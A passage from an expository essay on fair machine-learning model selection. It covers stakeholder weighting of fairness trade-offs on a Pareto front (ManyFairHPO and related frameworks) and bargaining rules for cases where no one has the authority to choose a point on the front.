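One could also combine BADR with the product. The outer problem accepts other objectives, so it could maximise the product of the reductions in several fairness gaps, using smooth approximations of the gaps. The inner problem would exclude models that are needlessly bad for a group, including the levelling-down selection in the 70-place example, which makes as many mistakes about A as the equal split and more about B. This would address a serious weakness of using fairness measures as players, but Tanji and colleagues did not test the combination.

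### Showing the front to people

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) argue that people should see the trade-offs before they set priorities. Their framework, ManyFairHPO, has three stages.

1. An evolutionary algorithm tries many settings for a model and looks for those that no other setting dominates on predictive performance and four fairness measures.
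2. Stakeholders study the conflicts between the measures, discuss what they could lead to, and give each objective a weight.
3. The framework selects the model with the best weighted sum.

The main argument for this order is that conflicts are hard to predict. Robertson and colleagues tested three types of model on five datasets and found that the conflicts depended strongly on the data and slightly on the type of model. On data from law school admissions, for example, the three group measures, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, did not conflict with each other, but all three conflicted with a measure of whether similar individuals receive similar decisions. Someone who had fixed the weights beforehand might have given up accuracy to resolve a conflict that didn't exist.

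Searching for all the objectives at once also worked well technically. Its models dominated those of an established fairness method in most trials for 9 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model type under demographic parity and, by the counts in the paper's table, for 8 of the 12 under equalised odds.

Robertson and colleagues illustrate the discussion stage with an imaginary university and its equality committee, which start by giving equal weight to performance and demographic parity. They then compare two models with similar error rates. The first, from the front for demographic parity, accepts 13 per cent of Black applicants and has a gap in acceptance rates of 18 percentage points. The second, from the front for individual fairness, accepts 8 per cent and has a gap of 23 points. But the first also accepts more unqualified Black applicants, and the university and committee worry that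 if these students struggle, their results could reinforce prejudice and bias future models. They change the weights to 0.5 for performance, 0.2 for demographic parity and 0.3 for individual fairness.

Seeing the consequences could plausibly change people's priorities in this way, but real stakeholders might not agree so easily. The final weighted sum also brings back the problems of units and unsupported points, which people could avoid by picking a model directly from the front.

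Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, also ask stakeholders to assign weights to accuracy and eight fairness measures. Each measure is a ratio between two groups' results, which makes it easier for non-experts to interpret. But the measures are related and can overlap, so a stakeholder may give one concern more weight than intended.

Champion (2025) argues in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* that a decision-maker with clear requirements can reasonably set priorities first, and that searching for a single solution is then the most efficient approach. Someone who can't state precise preferences can learn from the front, for example by finding *knee points*, where a small further improvement in one objective would cause a large loss in another. Many people would find such a point an attractive compromise, but not every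 front has one. In the 70-place example, the front is a straight line, so its shape doesn't favour any of the 16 splits.

### When nobody can choose

Choosing a point on the front requires someone with the ability and authority to do it. A committee may be deadlocked, or the only body with the power to decide may be a company that profits from one end of the front. Some systems retrain so often that nobody could review every new front. Within a training run, bargaining between gradients involves thousands of small compromises, too many for a committee to make by hand.

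A fixed rule is useful in these cases because the parties can agree on it before they know whom it will favour, and an auditor can check that the developer followed it. The product is a reasonable candidate when the players' units are arbitrary and everyone can gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is a serious alternative if equal shares of the possible gains matter more than the gains given up to achieve them.

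But using a rule doesn't settle who has the authority to choose, because someone still has to pick the players and the reference point. If a company has no right to pick a point on the front, it also has no right to pick a reference point that leads to the same result. A regulator or representatives of the affected groups could choose the players and the reference point before anyone computes the front. The rule's result could then be the default, and a decision-maker would have to give public reasons for departing from it.
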